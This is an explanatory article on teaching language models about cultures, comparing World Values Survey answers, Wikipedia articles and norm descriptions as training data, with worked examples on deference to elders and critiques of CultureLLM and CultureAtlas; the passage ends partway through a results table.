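# Wikipedia articles and written norm descriptions versus survey data for teaching language models about cultures

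## What it means to teach a language model about a culture

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Cultural adaptation means changing such a model, by prompting or further training, so that its output fits a given culture. This requires a source of information about the culture. Most early work used answers to the World Values Survey (WVS), a long-running international survey that asks nationally representative samples of people about their values. More recently, researchers have added descriptive text, mainly Wikipedia articles about cultures and norm descriptions, which are written statements of what people in a culture expect of one another in a particular kind of situation.

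### Why models need adapting

Without adaptation, language models tend to lean towards Western values. Researchers usually call this lean WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025) surveys 127 publications on culture in language technology and lists many evaluations in which models matched the values of WEIRD people better than those of others. These evaluations date from 2022 to 2025, so the models they tested are now a few generations old. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes the skew more narrowly, saying that many models take a perspective that is often male, White, American, liberal and wealthy.

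Part of the cause is that some societies write far more of the text that models learn from than others do. Another part is later training, when developers collect people's ratings of the model's answers and train it towards what the raters prefer. Sorensen and colleagues point out that this procedure optimizes for an average preference and treats disagreement between raters as noise.

A model's cultural lean matters most when a question has no culturally neutral answer. Suppose a young woman in Amman asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. A reply that treats the decision as hers alone implies a view of what children owe their parents that many people she knows might not share.

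### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that accommodate many value systems instead of one. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it, and a model would handle the question from Amman differently under each.

*Overton pluralism* is named after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model gives every reasonable answer: go, stay, or go once the family agrees. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. To train or test for this, a developer needs a list of views and evidence that people hold them. One could ask a sample of people the question, group similar answers, and poll people to find which groups of answers have some minimum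 level of support. The developer doesn't strictly need the exact share of people who hold each view, but Sorensen and colleagues suggest reporting it, because presenting a fringe view and a common one as equals creates a false balance.

*Steerable pluralism* means that a model can answer faithfully from a specified perspective. The perspective might be a philosophy, a single value or a group of people, so a developer could ask for the answer that fits Jordanian expectations about family. The data must contain enough about that perspective for the model to apply it to new cases, and the developer needs a way to judge the result, such as asking annotators who know the group. A change in the output alone is weak evidence that the answer is faithful, because a model can respond to a group's name with a stereotype, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*.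 Sorensen and colleagues see the same danger when the perspective is too broad, since a label such as "Arab" hides the differences among the people it covers.

*Distributional pluralism* is the most exacting of the three about data. Here the model should give each answer as often as the population does. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where x is the question, y an answer and g the group; P_M is the probability that the model gives the answer and P_H the proportion of people in the group who give it. If 60 per cent of a country's adults would tell the young woman to stay, the model should produce that answer about 60 per cent of the time. This takes counts of real answers from a sample that represents the group. For many open-ended questions nobody has such counts. The method also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and it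 gives no guidance on which population a general-purpose chatbot should match.

Cultural adaptation usually belongs with the steerable form, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it that way. But Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Surveys to Narratives* that most work of this kind tries to reproduce a culture's average values, which leaves out the disagreement that pluralism was meant to respect. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers up to October 2026 that stated both their form of pluralism and whose judgements defined success. Among the studies that compared countries or regions, they counted ten tests of the distributional form, seven of the steerable form, and none of whether a model could lay out the range of reasonable views within a country.

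Survey data include counts of responses, so they can support claims about how views are distributed. Encyclopedia articles and norm descriptions seldom include such counts, and collecting more of them will not show whether a model has the proportions right. They may still be better material for steering, where the model has to know what a perspective implies in a particular situation.

### Facts, practices, norms and values

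Researchers in this area use the word "culture" loosely. Liu and colleagues give a working definition that covers the collective ideas, shared language and social practices that people develop by interacting within a society. They divide culture into eleven elements, from dialects to works of art. Four kinds of content matter most for choosing training data, and deference to parents and elders involves all four.

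*Facts* are what a person can know about a culture without belonging to it. For example, Korean has different words for an older brother depending on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. *Practices* are what people do, such as the rites many South Korean families hold for their ancestors at the lunar new year. *Norms* are the rules by which people judge behaviour, and Liu and colleagues give obedience to one's parents as an example. You can't tell directly from a norm how many people follow it. *Values* are what people consider important or desirable, ranked against other things they care about, such as family approval against independence.

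The four can be inconsistent in a single person. A man may stand up when his uncle enters the room (a practice) because he knows his family would think him rude if he stayed seated (a norm), yet care little for his elders' approval (a value). Adilazuarda and colleagues cite research going back to the 1970s on the gap between people's reported attitudes and their behavior. A model may therefore misjudge how people act even if it has learned what they value, and rules of politeness are a poor guide to what people want from life.

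What counts as learning a culture "correctly" also depends on whether the model is learning facts, values or norms. One can check a fact against a reference work. A question about values usually has no single right answer for a whole country, because people there give a range of answers. Norms fall between facts and values, since people can agree that a rule exists but disagree about whether it deserves respect.

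### Country and language as stand-ins

Researchers cannot sample "a culture" directly, so they use something they can identify instead. Liu and colleagues found that most current work relies on country borders or on the standard form of a language. These are convenient because survey organisations sample by country and each text is written in a particular language.

Country and language are both rough substitutes for culture. Liu and colleagues give the example of tofu pudding, which is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, so a question about how people in China eat it has no single answer. Religious and linguistic communities also extend across national borders. Wu and Bodhwani conclude that researchers should not treat country, language, values and practices as interchangeable.

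Adilazuarda and colleagues had to make such substitutions to compare the three sources. They defined ten cultures by language and region, used Iraq and Jordan to represent Arab culture, and acknowledged that this ignores subcultures, ethnicity and religion. They represented Spanish culture with Argentina and Mexico but used the Wikipedia article on the culture of Spain, so the same label referred to different people in different sources.

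Averaging over a country can completely hide a model's errors. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50 per cent for the whole population. If the groups were the old and the young, and option A were obedience to one's parents, the model would match the national figure but be badly wrong about both age groups.

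### Deference to elders in the three sources

The same custom looks quite different depending on which source a developer uses. Adilazuarda and colleagues print samples of their training material side by side, including two about parents and elders.

In the WVS sample, respondents rate the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud" on a four-step scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The statement concerns a value, and respondents answer only for themselves. A model trained on examples made from these answers could learn that people in one country endorse the goal more strongly than people in another. If the developers kept the full set of answers and not only the average, the model could also learn how divided each country is. The answers do not show what a son should do when his father is wrong in front of guests, or why people agree with the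 statement. Two countries with identical figures may have quite different ideas of what makes a parent proud.

The Wikipedia sample comes from the opening of the article on Arab culture and does not mention elders. It places the culture between the Atlantic and the Arabian Sea and traces its formation to a succession of religions and empires. This is normal for an encyclopedia, where manners are one topic among architecture, cinema and food. Some articles about national cultures do discuss elders. One about South Korea might explain that a one-year age difference decides who is senior, that the younger person then has to use honorific speech, and that people often attribute the custom to Confucianism although it owes much to schools under Japanese colonial rule. A model could learn the vocabulary, the practice and some history from this, including that the popular explanation is in doubt.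 It would learn little about how strictly people in their twenties follow the custom today.

The norm description comes from NormAd, a dataset of short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, each tied to a written norm and a judgement of acceptability. The background notes for Egypt state that, generally, "the younger defer to the older through showing respect". Other notes cover greeting everyone present when joining a group and keeping the sole of one's shoe out of sight. Of the sources, this one describes behaviour most directly. A model could learn from it to judge a scene in which a young guest walks past the grandfather without a word. But it is also the most likely to teach a rule without its exceptions. The word "generally" is the only sign that some Egyptians might act otherwise, and there is no guidance for an office where the manager is 28 and the clerk is 60.

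For the woman in Amman, the survey could help a model estimate how much weight people around her give to their parents' pride. An article could explain how families and work have changed in the region, and a norm description could help with raising the subject respectfully at home. None of them answers her question. Adilazuarda and colleagues expected descriptive text to add "more objective" accounts of culture to the survey data, but objectivity is hard to compare between texts about such different things.

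### How developers train and test the models

The easiest way to adapt a model is to prompt it, for example by telling it to act as a chatbot that understands Egypt's cultural context. Such a prompt can draw only on what the model learned in its original training, so it helps little if that training contained little about Egypt. Developers usually supply new material in bulk by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. This adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it becomes more likely to produce text of that kind.

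An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that developers add to a model and train while keeping the original weights frozen. A team can train one adapter for each culture and switch on the Korean one for Korean users, without storing a complete model for every country.

To find out whether the training helped, researchers need a task with known answers. Adilazuarda and colleagues mainly used the detection of offensive messages, on the reasoning that what counts as offensive varies between cultures, and scored it with *F1*. This score runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision, the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, with recall, the share of offensive messages that the model flags:

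F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a set of messages contains 100 offensive ones, and a model flags 80 messages, 60 of them correctly. Its precision is 75 per cent, its recall is 60 per cent, and its F1 is about 67. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low, so a model cannot earn a high score by flagging only the few messages it is surest of. A model could improve at spotting insults in Korean without learning anything about how Koreans treat their parents and other elders.

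Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing knowledge. Researchers check for this with *MMLU*, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in subjects such as mathematics, biology and chemistry. Training on Egyptian manners should not change what a model knows about chemistry, so a marked change in the MMLU score after cultural training suggests a side effect.

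## Survey answers as training data

The World Values Survey is the oldest of the three sources. It grew out of the European Values Study in 1981, and social scientists have since run it in more than 120 societies, with a new wave about every five years. They designed it to study how values change and how those changes affect economies and political systems, not to train language models. Their research only requires comparisons between countries and decades, but a language model needs more than that to reply to one person about one situation.

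### How the survey works

Researchers who train language models on the World Values Survey have mostly used wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022. In each country, a national team draws a random sample of adults who live in private households, whatever their citizenship or language. The survey requires an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants, and at least 1,500 in large and diverse countries such as China and Brazil. An effective sample of 1,200 gives the same precision as a simple random sample of that size, so a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned smaller samples than the rules require.

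Sampling methods vary by country, and so do the people left out, as three documents from the World Values Survey Association show. According to *World Values Survey Wave 7 in South Korea*, Gallup Korea drew its sample from eight regions but skipped Jeju Island, which it put at under 1 per cent of the population. Jeju has its own language and customs. *World Values Survey Wave 7 in Russia* records that the Russian team excluded prisons, military settlements and hospitals. According to *World Values Survey Wave 7 in New Zeland*, researchers posted questionnaires to people on the electoral roll, which covers citizens and permanent residents but not people on temporary visas. A "nationally representative" sample therefore roughly represents settled adults in ordinary homes.

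In most countries an interviewer meets the respondent in person, reads out each question and records one of a fixed set of answers. These options make answers comparable across tens of thousands of interviews, but they leave no room for qualifications. A respondent cannot, for example, answer the statement about making one's parents proud with "my mother, yes, but not my father".

Li and colleagues, whose method comes next, used version 5 of the data from wave 7 of the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers 64 countries and territories. Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe are the only ones in sub-Saharan Africa. South Africa, Ghana, all of French-speaking West Africa and Saudi Arabia are missing. France, Italy and Spain took part in the European Values Study instead, so a developer who downloads only the WVS data won't get them. India and Uzbekistan were missing until the WVS organisers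 added them in a final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. Wave 7 now has 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from the German data archive GESIS. The WVS began its eighth wave in January 2024 and plans to finish it this year.

### From 50 questions to a set of training examples

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method for turning survey answers into training data. The models it used are long out of date, but researchers still copy the method or compare their own with it. Its appeal was its low cost. Text from under-represented cultures is expensive to collect, whereas the survey answers already existed, and training a model for one culture cost about $6.

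They began by choosing 50 of the survey's 294 questions, aiming to cover seven topics and keeping questions on which the cultural experts and language models they consulted were equally confident. The resulting list gives an odd picture of a culture. Nine questions concern the conduct of elections, such as how often someone bribes voters, and seven concern the respondent's neighbourhood, such as how often robberies happen there. Answers to these questions reflect what people believe is happening around them rather than what they value. Only two questions are directly about parents, the one about making them proud and one about whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for them.

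Next, Li and colleagues defined nine cultures by language and averaged the survey responses to get one answer per question for each culture. For Arabic they averaged responses from Jordan and Iraq, and for Spanish those from Mexico and Argentina, after checking by hand that the countries in each pair did not diverge too far. In their example, on whether men make better political leaders than women, the Arabic answer is "strongly agree" and the English answer, from the United States, is "disagree".

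They then rewrote each survey question as an instruction to a chatbot: answer from 1 to 4, here are the four options, choose only one. This gave them 50 examples for each culture, too few for reliable fine-tuning, so they multiplied the examples by paraphrase. The language model GPT-4 rewrote each question using different sentence structures. A program converted the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and discarded any rewrite whose similarity to the original was 0.8 or lower on a scale where 1 is identical. They kept five rewrites of each question. In each of these, another program marked nouns, verbs and other words that could change, GPT-4 suggested synonyms, and the similarity filter ran again, leaving two versions. That makes

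50 questions × 5 rewrites × 2 versions = 500 new examples.

The answer stays the same throughout. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of examples from 500 to 1,000, scores fell. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless puts the method's output at around 1,000 examples per culture in its own comparison.

Paraphrasing adds training examples, but the data still contain only 50 answers about each culture. A paraphrase can also change the meaning of the original. In one that passed the filter, a wish to make one's parents proud became a hope to "bring vanity to my parents". Such errors may be rare, since 50 people with a good command of English rated the similarity of 100 pairs of originals and paraphrases at 4.6 out of 5 on average.

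Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate GPT-3.5 model for each of the nine cultures, and one more on all nine data sets together. The training text was in English. When they translated it into local languages, the results got worse, which they attributed to the model's better command of English.

They tested the models on 59 datasets, mostly by asking whether a message was offensive, hateful, biased or spam. The separate models beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1 per cent on average and roughly matched GPT-4. The combined model gained a little over 4 per cent. They also tried adding Wikipedia text about each culture to the prompt, which made little difference. But the survey answers were used for training, so the gap between the two results may reflect the method as well as the source.

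The gain may not have come from learning about cultures. Training on the 50 original examples alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Consistent improvement came only with the paraphrases, which contain no new cultural information. The repetition may have helped the model learn the 50 answers. But Li and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3.5 often discussed several perspectives or asked for context, while the trained models gave a definite answer, which is an advantage on a test where only "yes" or "no" counts. Some of the tests also have little to do with culture. The paper describes one of the six collections for Korean as English posts from Reddit.

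### What an average throws away

Suppose that people in two countries, A and B, respond to the statement about making their parents proud as follows. The percentages are invented.

| Answer | Country A | Country B | B, under 45 | B, 45 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Strongly agree | 10 | 50 | 10 | 90 |
| 2. Agree | 80 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| 3. Disagree | 10 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 4. Strongly disagree | 0 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
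| Average | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Both countries average 2.0, so both become "agree" in the training data. That is a fair summary of A, but only 15 per cent of people in B gave that answer, which ties it for the least popular of the four. The two age groups in B, equal in size here, hold nearly opposite views, and a young person there who asks the model about family expectations will get an answer that 70 per cent of people her age reject.

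The way fine-tuning works makes this worse. For each example, training penalises the model by −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability it gives to the answer y in the data. If every example for country B has the answer "agree", the penalty is smallest when the model gives "agree" a probability of 1, so training pushes it towards complete certainty. Suppose the developers used each respondent's own answer instead. The average penalty would then be

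−Σ p(y) log q(y),

where p(y) is the share of respondents who chose y, and this is smallest when q(y) equals p(y) for every answer. The model would learn the split of 50, 15, 20 and 15 per cent. With the respondents' ages in the examples, it could learn the split for each age group too.

The disagreement was lost because of how Li and colleagues chose to process the data, but the survey's own records still contain it.

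### Attitudes and behaviour

Li and colleagues justified using the WVS with the theory that attitudes and behaviour are consistent, citing a 1981 review chapter by the psychologists Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite the same chapter as evidence that attitudes and behaviour diverge.

The classic demonstration of a gap between what people say and what they do is the sociologist Richard LaPiere's *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934). LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple at a time of widespread hostility to Chinese people. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90 per cent said no. The comparison is flawed because the person who answered the letter may not have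 been the one at the desk, and most owners would not have pictured a well-dressed couple travelling with a white professor.

Better studies found a weaker but real connection. Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen of them in *Attitudes versus Actions* (1969) and reported that the correlation between attitude and behaviour seldom exceeded 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Stephen Kraus's later meta-analysis of 88 studies, *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995), found an average of 0.38. Squaring 0.38 gives about 0.14, so differences in attitude accounted for roughly 14 per cent of the differences in behaviour. Knowing a person's attitude is therefore much more useful than having no information, but it's still a poor basis for predicting what that person will do.

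The average also hides large variation. In their chapter, Fazio and Zanna argued that attitudes predict behaviour better when people form them through direct experience. During a housing shortage at Cornell University, for example, Dennis Regan and Fazio (1977) found that students sleeping on temporary beds and students who had only heard about the problem held similar views about it. But the correlation between students' views and whether they would take action was about 0.42 for those on temporary beds and 0.04 for the others. A survey answer about caring for elderly parents may therefore predict behaviour better when it comes from someone who has done it than from a 20-year-old who hasn't, but averaging gives the two equal weight.

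How well a survey answer predicts behaviour also depends on how closely the question matches that behaviour. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) followed a group of American women for two years to see whether they used the contraceptive pill. The women's attitude to birth control in general had a correlation of only 0.08 with their use of the pill, compared with 0.57 for their attitude to using the pill themselves in the next two years. Most of the 50 questions in CultureLLM are about general attitudes.

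People's survey answers can differ from their behavior, and how much this matters depends on what the model is for. A user who wants to know whether her parents will disapprove of a plan needs to know what people of their generation believe, even if they behave differently. The gap is more serious when developers train a model on stated values and then expect it to judge conduct.

### Bias in the answers

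People also tend to give interviewers answers that make them look good, which is called social desirability bias. People exaggerate what their society admires, so this bias can differ by culture and distort comparisons between countries. Philip Brenner's *Exceptional Behavior or Exceptional Identity?* (2011) compared the church attendance people reported in surveys with what they wrote in diaries of how they spent their time. Americans and Canadians overstated their attendance considerably, and most Europeans overstated theirs much less.

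How the WVS team collects answers may add to the problem. People are usually franker when they fill in a form alone than when they face an interviewer. In wave 7, most countries used face-to-face interviews, but Canadians and the Dutch answered online, and Americans answered online or by telephone. When a model learns that Americans are less devoted to their parents than Jordanians, part of the difference could come from whether an interviewer was present.

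A second problem is that people judge themselves against those around them. A man who calls his mother once a week may consider himself a devoted son if most men in his town call once a month, but a neglectful one if most visit every day. Steven Heine and colleagues studied this reference-group effect in *What's Wrong With Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002). Experts on the region agreed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, but ordinary rating scales did not show this. The expected difference became clearer when the researchers changed the group people compared themselves with. The effect should be strongest for vague questions about oneself, and weaker for questions such as whether the government should have the right to read everyone's email.

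Translation is a third source of error. The WVS supplies its questionnaire in English, Arabic, Russian and Spanish, and each national team must translate it into every language that at least 15 per cent of the population speaks. Central staff check the translations before interviews begin. Speakers of smaller languages still have to answer in another language, and "strongly agree" may not be equally strong everywhere. CultureLLM then discards the translations. A model trained on its Arabic data learns from an English sentence, several English paraphrases of it and a number, not from the words that people in Jordan and Iraq responded to.

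### Abstract questions and concrete situations

Survey answers may be too general to use even after a developer corrects for all of these biases. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking people how important family is to them does little to help a model recognise offensive language. They give the example of the "OK" hand sign, which is friendly in the United States but rude in Turkey.

Training on survey answers has had mixed results. After a Llama model was trained on answers from Arabic-speaking countries, its F1 score for spotting offensive Arabic rose from 38.7 to 52.8, but the untrained model scored 76.2 when a prompt told it to consider the culture. On a test of gender bias in Chinese, training on Chinese survey answers cut the score from 16.7 to 8.2, even though several of the 50 survey questions are about women's work and leadership. Learning what the average respondent thinks of women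 in politics apparently does not teach a model to recognise a sexist remark. With the prompt instead of training, the model scored zero on the same test.

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether general values predict specific judgements. Its dataset, Re3Culture, contains answers from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 from each country. The researchers chose people with a sustained connection to the culture, judged by factors such as nationality, language and years of residence, and aimed for a spread of ages, genders and either regions or ethnic groups.

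Each participant filled in two standard questionnaires about values. One was the PVQ-21, which measures ten broad values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including conformity (respecting rules and expectations) and self-direction (choosing for oneself). Participants then picked realistic situations they considered important and distinctive in their own culture. For each, they selected the relevant values, ranked them, and wrote the reply they thought an adviser should give. Altogether they answered more than 6,000 such questions.

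Yao and colleagues then checked whether people's questionnaire answers predicted their own rankings. For every pair of values that a person had ranked differently in a situation, they compared that order with the order in the person's questionnaire. The two matched about 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Questionnaires from people with very different profiles were worse at predicting the person's rankings, so the answers held some information, but they were close to useless for predicting a particular judgement.

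Part of the reason is that priorities change with the subject. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law, rights and social justice (0.201 to 0.153). But they gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity in questions about personal life choices (0.361 to 0.115), so no single ranking could fit both. The woman in Amman with a job offer abroad is asking about a personal life choice, but also about her family, and a general score for obedience would not show which consideration people around her would put first.

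The 53 per cent figure has several limitations. Yao and colleagues used the PVQ-21, and the WVS might do better or worse. A language model translated the participants' chosen values into Schwartz's ten categories, and any mistakes it made would lower the score. Yao and colleagues also selected situations in which reasonable people could disagree, which are the hardest to predict. The test concerns individuals, whereas an average over 1,200 people cancels out much of the noise in single answers, so national figures could predict national tendencies better than one person's questionnaire predicts that person's choices. The study also didn't observe behaviour, since the situated answers are self-reports too, though more specific than those in the questionnaire.

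Two other findings bear on CultureLLM. On Schwartz's values, the average difference between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, almost as large as the 0.354 between cultures, so real populations can be nearly as divided as country B in the table. People also sometimes reached the same conclusion for different reasons. A participant from Singapore wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation because information should be accurate, while a participant from China wanted the same because falsehoods threaten public order. Their answers would have looked identical on a four-point scale, but a model would need their reasons to answer the next question in either person's terms.

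### What surveys do well

The WVS's sampling documents describe who was surveyed. They show, for example, that the Korean team left out Jeju and the Russian team left out soldiers' settlements. Statisticians can weight the answers to allow for some of the imbalances. Re3Culture has much richer answers but a less clearly defined sample. Yao and colleagues recruited participants through commercial annotation companies, required some familiarity with language models, and state that they did not aim for exact national representation.

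The WVS also publishes individual records for free, with each respondent's age, sex, education and region. A developer can use them to compare young Jordanian women with men of their fathers' generation. Samples shrink quickly as groups are defined more narrowly, and a group of 150 people has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. But the developer knows the size of that error and can decide whether it is tolerable. The records also contain the counts of answers needed for distributional pluralism.

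Another advantage of surveys is that different teams ask many of the same questions in the same way every few years, so a developer can see whether an attitude has shifted and replace the old figures. Li and colleagues also chose the WVS because its answers come from people in each culture. They considered these answers more objective than collections of norms that researchers had extracted from English or Chinese text.

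Several of CultureLLM's faults are avoidable. A developer could choose questions that are about values, train on the full spread of answers and keep the age groups separate. They could also turn survey answers into specific situations, as in the 2026 dataset PLURAL, and some surveys include direct questions about norms. Even then, the answers would have the biases of self-report, and some countries would still be missing. The terms of the WVS wave 7 data also prohibit commercial use.

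## Wikipedia articles as training text

Unlike the World Values Survey, Wikipedia allows commercial use of its text, as long as people credit the source and share adapted versions on the same terms. It also describes the cultures of countries that the survey missed. Adilazuarda and colleagues trained models on largely unchanged articles about ten cultures. For CultureAtlas, an earlier dataset, researchers extracted individual statements from tens of thousands of pages.

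### Training on a whole article

A Wikipedia page contains code for links, tables and footnotes, so a developer first runs a program to strip it out. Programs differ in what they remove. *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* (Johnson and Lescak, 2022) describes one that removes tables, lists and reference sections, and another that keeps the standard text Wikipedia automatically inserts into many pages.

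The developer then fine-tunes the model to predict the article piece by piece. If the article consists of the pieces w₁ to w_T, training reduces

−Σ log q(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

where q is the probability that the model gives to each piece after seeing the ones before it. This is the same kind of penalty as in training on survey answers. There, however, the model only had to predict an answer, whereas here it has to predict every word. A sentence about medieval palaces therefore counts as much as an equally long one about how to greet a grandfather. Long articles also outweigh short ones unless the developer evens them out.

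Training on whole articles preserves context. If one sentence states that younger Koreans use honorific speech to their seniors and the next describes when friends drop it, the model is trained on both. But an encyclopedia article doesn't show anyone asking for advice, so it doesn't train the model to apply the description to a user's problem.

### Extracting single statements: CultureAtlas

In *No Culture Left Behind*, Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built CultureAtlas from a list of topics for each country, such as holidays, dining etiquette, marriage and honorifics. They downloaded the matching Wikipedia pages and the pages within two links of them. For example, links could lead from Chinese holidays to Chinese New Year, and then to red envelopes, the packets of money that people give at New Year. They also collected each page's version in the culture's main language and translated it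 into English.

One statement Fung and colleagues extracted is that in southern China, married people typically give red envelopes to unmarried people, most of them children. To build the dataset, the researchers first used a small language model to sort sentences into general assertions and specific facts. They discarded the specific facts, such as how many Chinese universities appeared in a 2020 ranking. They then rewrote the remaining sentences to make sense on their own, by replacing unclear pronouns and adding context from earlier in the paragraph.

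Next, a language model filled in a profile of the people and places the statement concerns. The profile has fields for country, region, ethnic group, religion, age, gender, marital status and occupation, and the model enters "N/A" for anything the statement neither mentions nor implies. For the red envelopes, the country is China, the age group includes children, and religion and occupation are "N/A". The region field fits less well, because it is for cities, states and provinces, and southern China is none of these. The marital status field is also limited, since it can show that the custom involves married and single people, but not which of them give the money.

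Fung and colleagues also generated false statements to test whether a model could tell real customs from invented ones. They gave a language model each true statement and asked for untrue norms on the same topic. For the red envelopes, the model produced the false norm that Chinese students give their teachers envelopes with thank-you notes at the end of term. The researchers then used GPT-4 to remove the obviously absurd statements and a web search to remove any that had support online.

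This method labels a plausible custom false if the search finds no support for it, which is risky for cultures that people have written little about online. It can also mislabel customs from well-documented cultures. For example, it labels as false the statement that Indians commonly mix their rice with chutney. People in Andhra Pradesh do this with *pachadi*, a local kind of chutney, so a model trained on this label would learn to reject a real regional custom.

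### How large and how reliable CultureAtlas is

The 41,000 pages contained 907,000 sentences. Fung and colleagues kept 127,000 as general cultural knowledge, and 21,000 of these had a profile and were relevant to breaking a norm. They report that the first filter passed about 52 per cent of sentences, so later steps must have removed most of those. They set aside 10,000 statements for testing and offered the rest for training.

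The dataset covers 193 countries, more than 10,000 cities and 2,557 ethnic and linguistic groups, but the number of groups overstates how well it covers them. The Hittites and the Etruscans, who died out in antiquity, each have more entries than the Igbo, who number in the tens of millions. Notre, a small language of Benin, has more than 100 entries, perhaps because the program mislabeled entries about Notre-Dame.

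Five people judged the quality of ten random samples from each processing step. Only 49.5 per cent of the original sentences passed, compared with 93.2 per cent after processing. The pass rate for false statements rose from 81.1 to 92.0 per cent with the two checks. The low rate for original sentences shows how much a sentence can lose when separated from its article. But ten samples per step are very few for a dataset of this size, and the judges came from well-documented cultures, such as those of the United States, China, Korea and India.

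Fung and colleagues then asked several models, all now long out of date, whether statements were true or false. ChatGPT had an F1 score of 93.1. The best open model, Vicuna-13B, scored 73.7, and four versions of Llama 2 scored between 32.7 and 69.7. If half the statements were true, always answering "true" would give a score of about 67, higher than three of the four Llama 2 versions.

The models had particular trouble with details about who follows a custom. The smaller Llama 2 model scored 33.6 on statements that apply whatever a person's marital status, but only 13.7 on those that depend on it, like the one about red envelopes. It also scored lower on region-specific customs (22.1) than on general ones (35.0). Fung and colleagues tested what models knew but did not train one on CultureAtlas, so they didn't find out whether doing so would help.

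### What further training can add

One objection to both methods is that developers already include Wikipedia in *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. According to Johnson and Lescak, Wikipedia supplied more than half of the training text for BERT, an influential model from 2018. A model that has already learned from the article on Arab culture might gain nothing from seeing it again.

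However, a model can't always use what was in its pretraining text. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) tested whether models could pick out the names of Arab and Western foods, places and people in a passage. Models often failed on names that appeared fewer than ten times in a large sample of web text, and further training might help with these. But they also struggled with some Arabic names that appeared more than a million times, because many of these are also ordinary words. *Makloube*, for example, is a popular dish, but the word also means "flipped". Llama 3.3 identified Arab places about 81 per cent of the time in Arabic and 99 per cent in English. Training on more text about those places would not necessarily fix a problem that comes from how the model handles Arabic.

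Later training may also make cultural knowledge less prominent in a model. In *The Culture Funnel* (2026), Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, used a language model to tag 5.6 million samples from ten datasets by subject, task, language, place and type of cultural content. About 65 per cent of the samples from a pretraining corpus had some cultural content, compared with 12 per cent in a set for teaching models to follow instructions, 18 per cent in a set for aligning them with people's preferences, and 0.76 per cent in a set for teaching them to reason.

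The fall from 65 per cent is less dramatic than it seems. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents from the pretraining corpus but only the user's request in the later datasets, and a long web page is much more likely to mention a festival than a one-line request is. They also sampled the pretraining corpus fairly evenly across languages, so English made up only about 12 per cent of the sample. Mathematics problems, which seldom need cultural content, made up 89 per cent of the reasoning set.

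Subject matter doesn't explain all of the fall. Even within the arts and humanities, the share with cultural content dropped from 88 per cent in pretraining to 49 per cent in the instruction set and 36 per cent in the alignment set. These figures don't measure how much a model forgets between stages, and Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know.

All of the percentages depend on what counts as cultural, and people disagreed about that. Three native speakers of each language labelled the same 100 prompts, choosing one of several kinds of cultural content or none. Sahu and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It ranged from 0.24 in French to 0.57 in Korean, and was 0.32 in English. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions below about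 0.67. Some of the disagreement was probably about which kind of cultural content a prompt had, not whether it had any. The tags are also very broad, and count a request to add up the costs of a wedding in rupees as cultural.

Sahu and colleagues also tested two ways of using the tags. They translated 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages, which gave 3.1 million training samples. First, they took a finished model, Tiny Aya Global, and trained it further on only the 15 per cent of samples that had cultural content. Then they trained an unfinished version of the model on the full set twice, once unchanged and once with the tags written into the text. The table shows accuracy in per cent and the change in percentage points.

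| Test | Finished model | Change after cultural samples | Full set, no tags | Change with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday cultural facts) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
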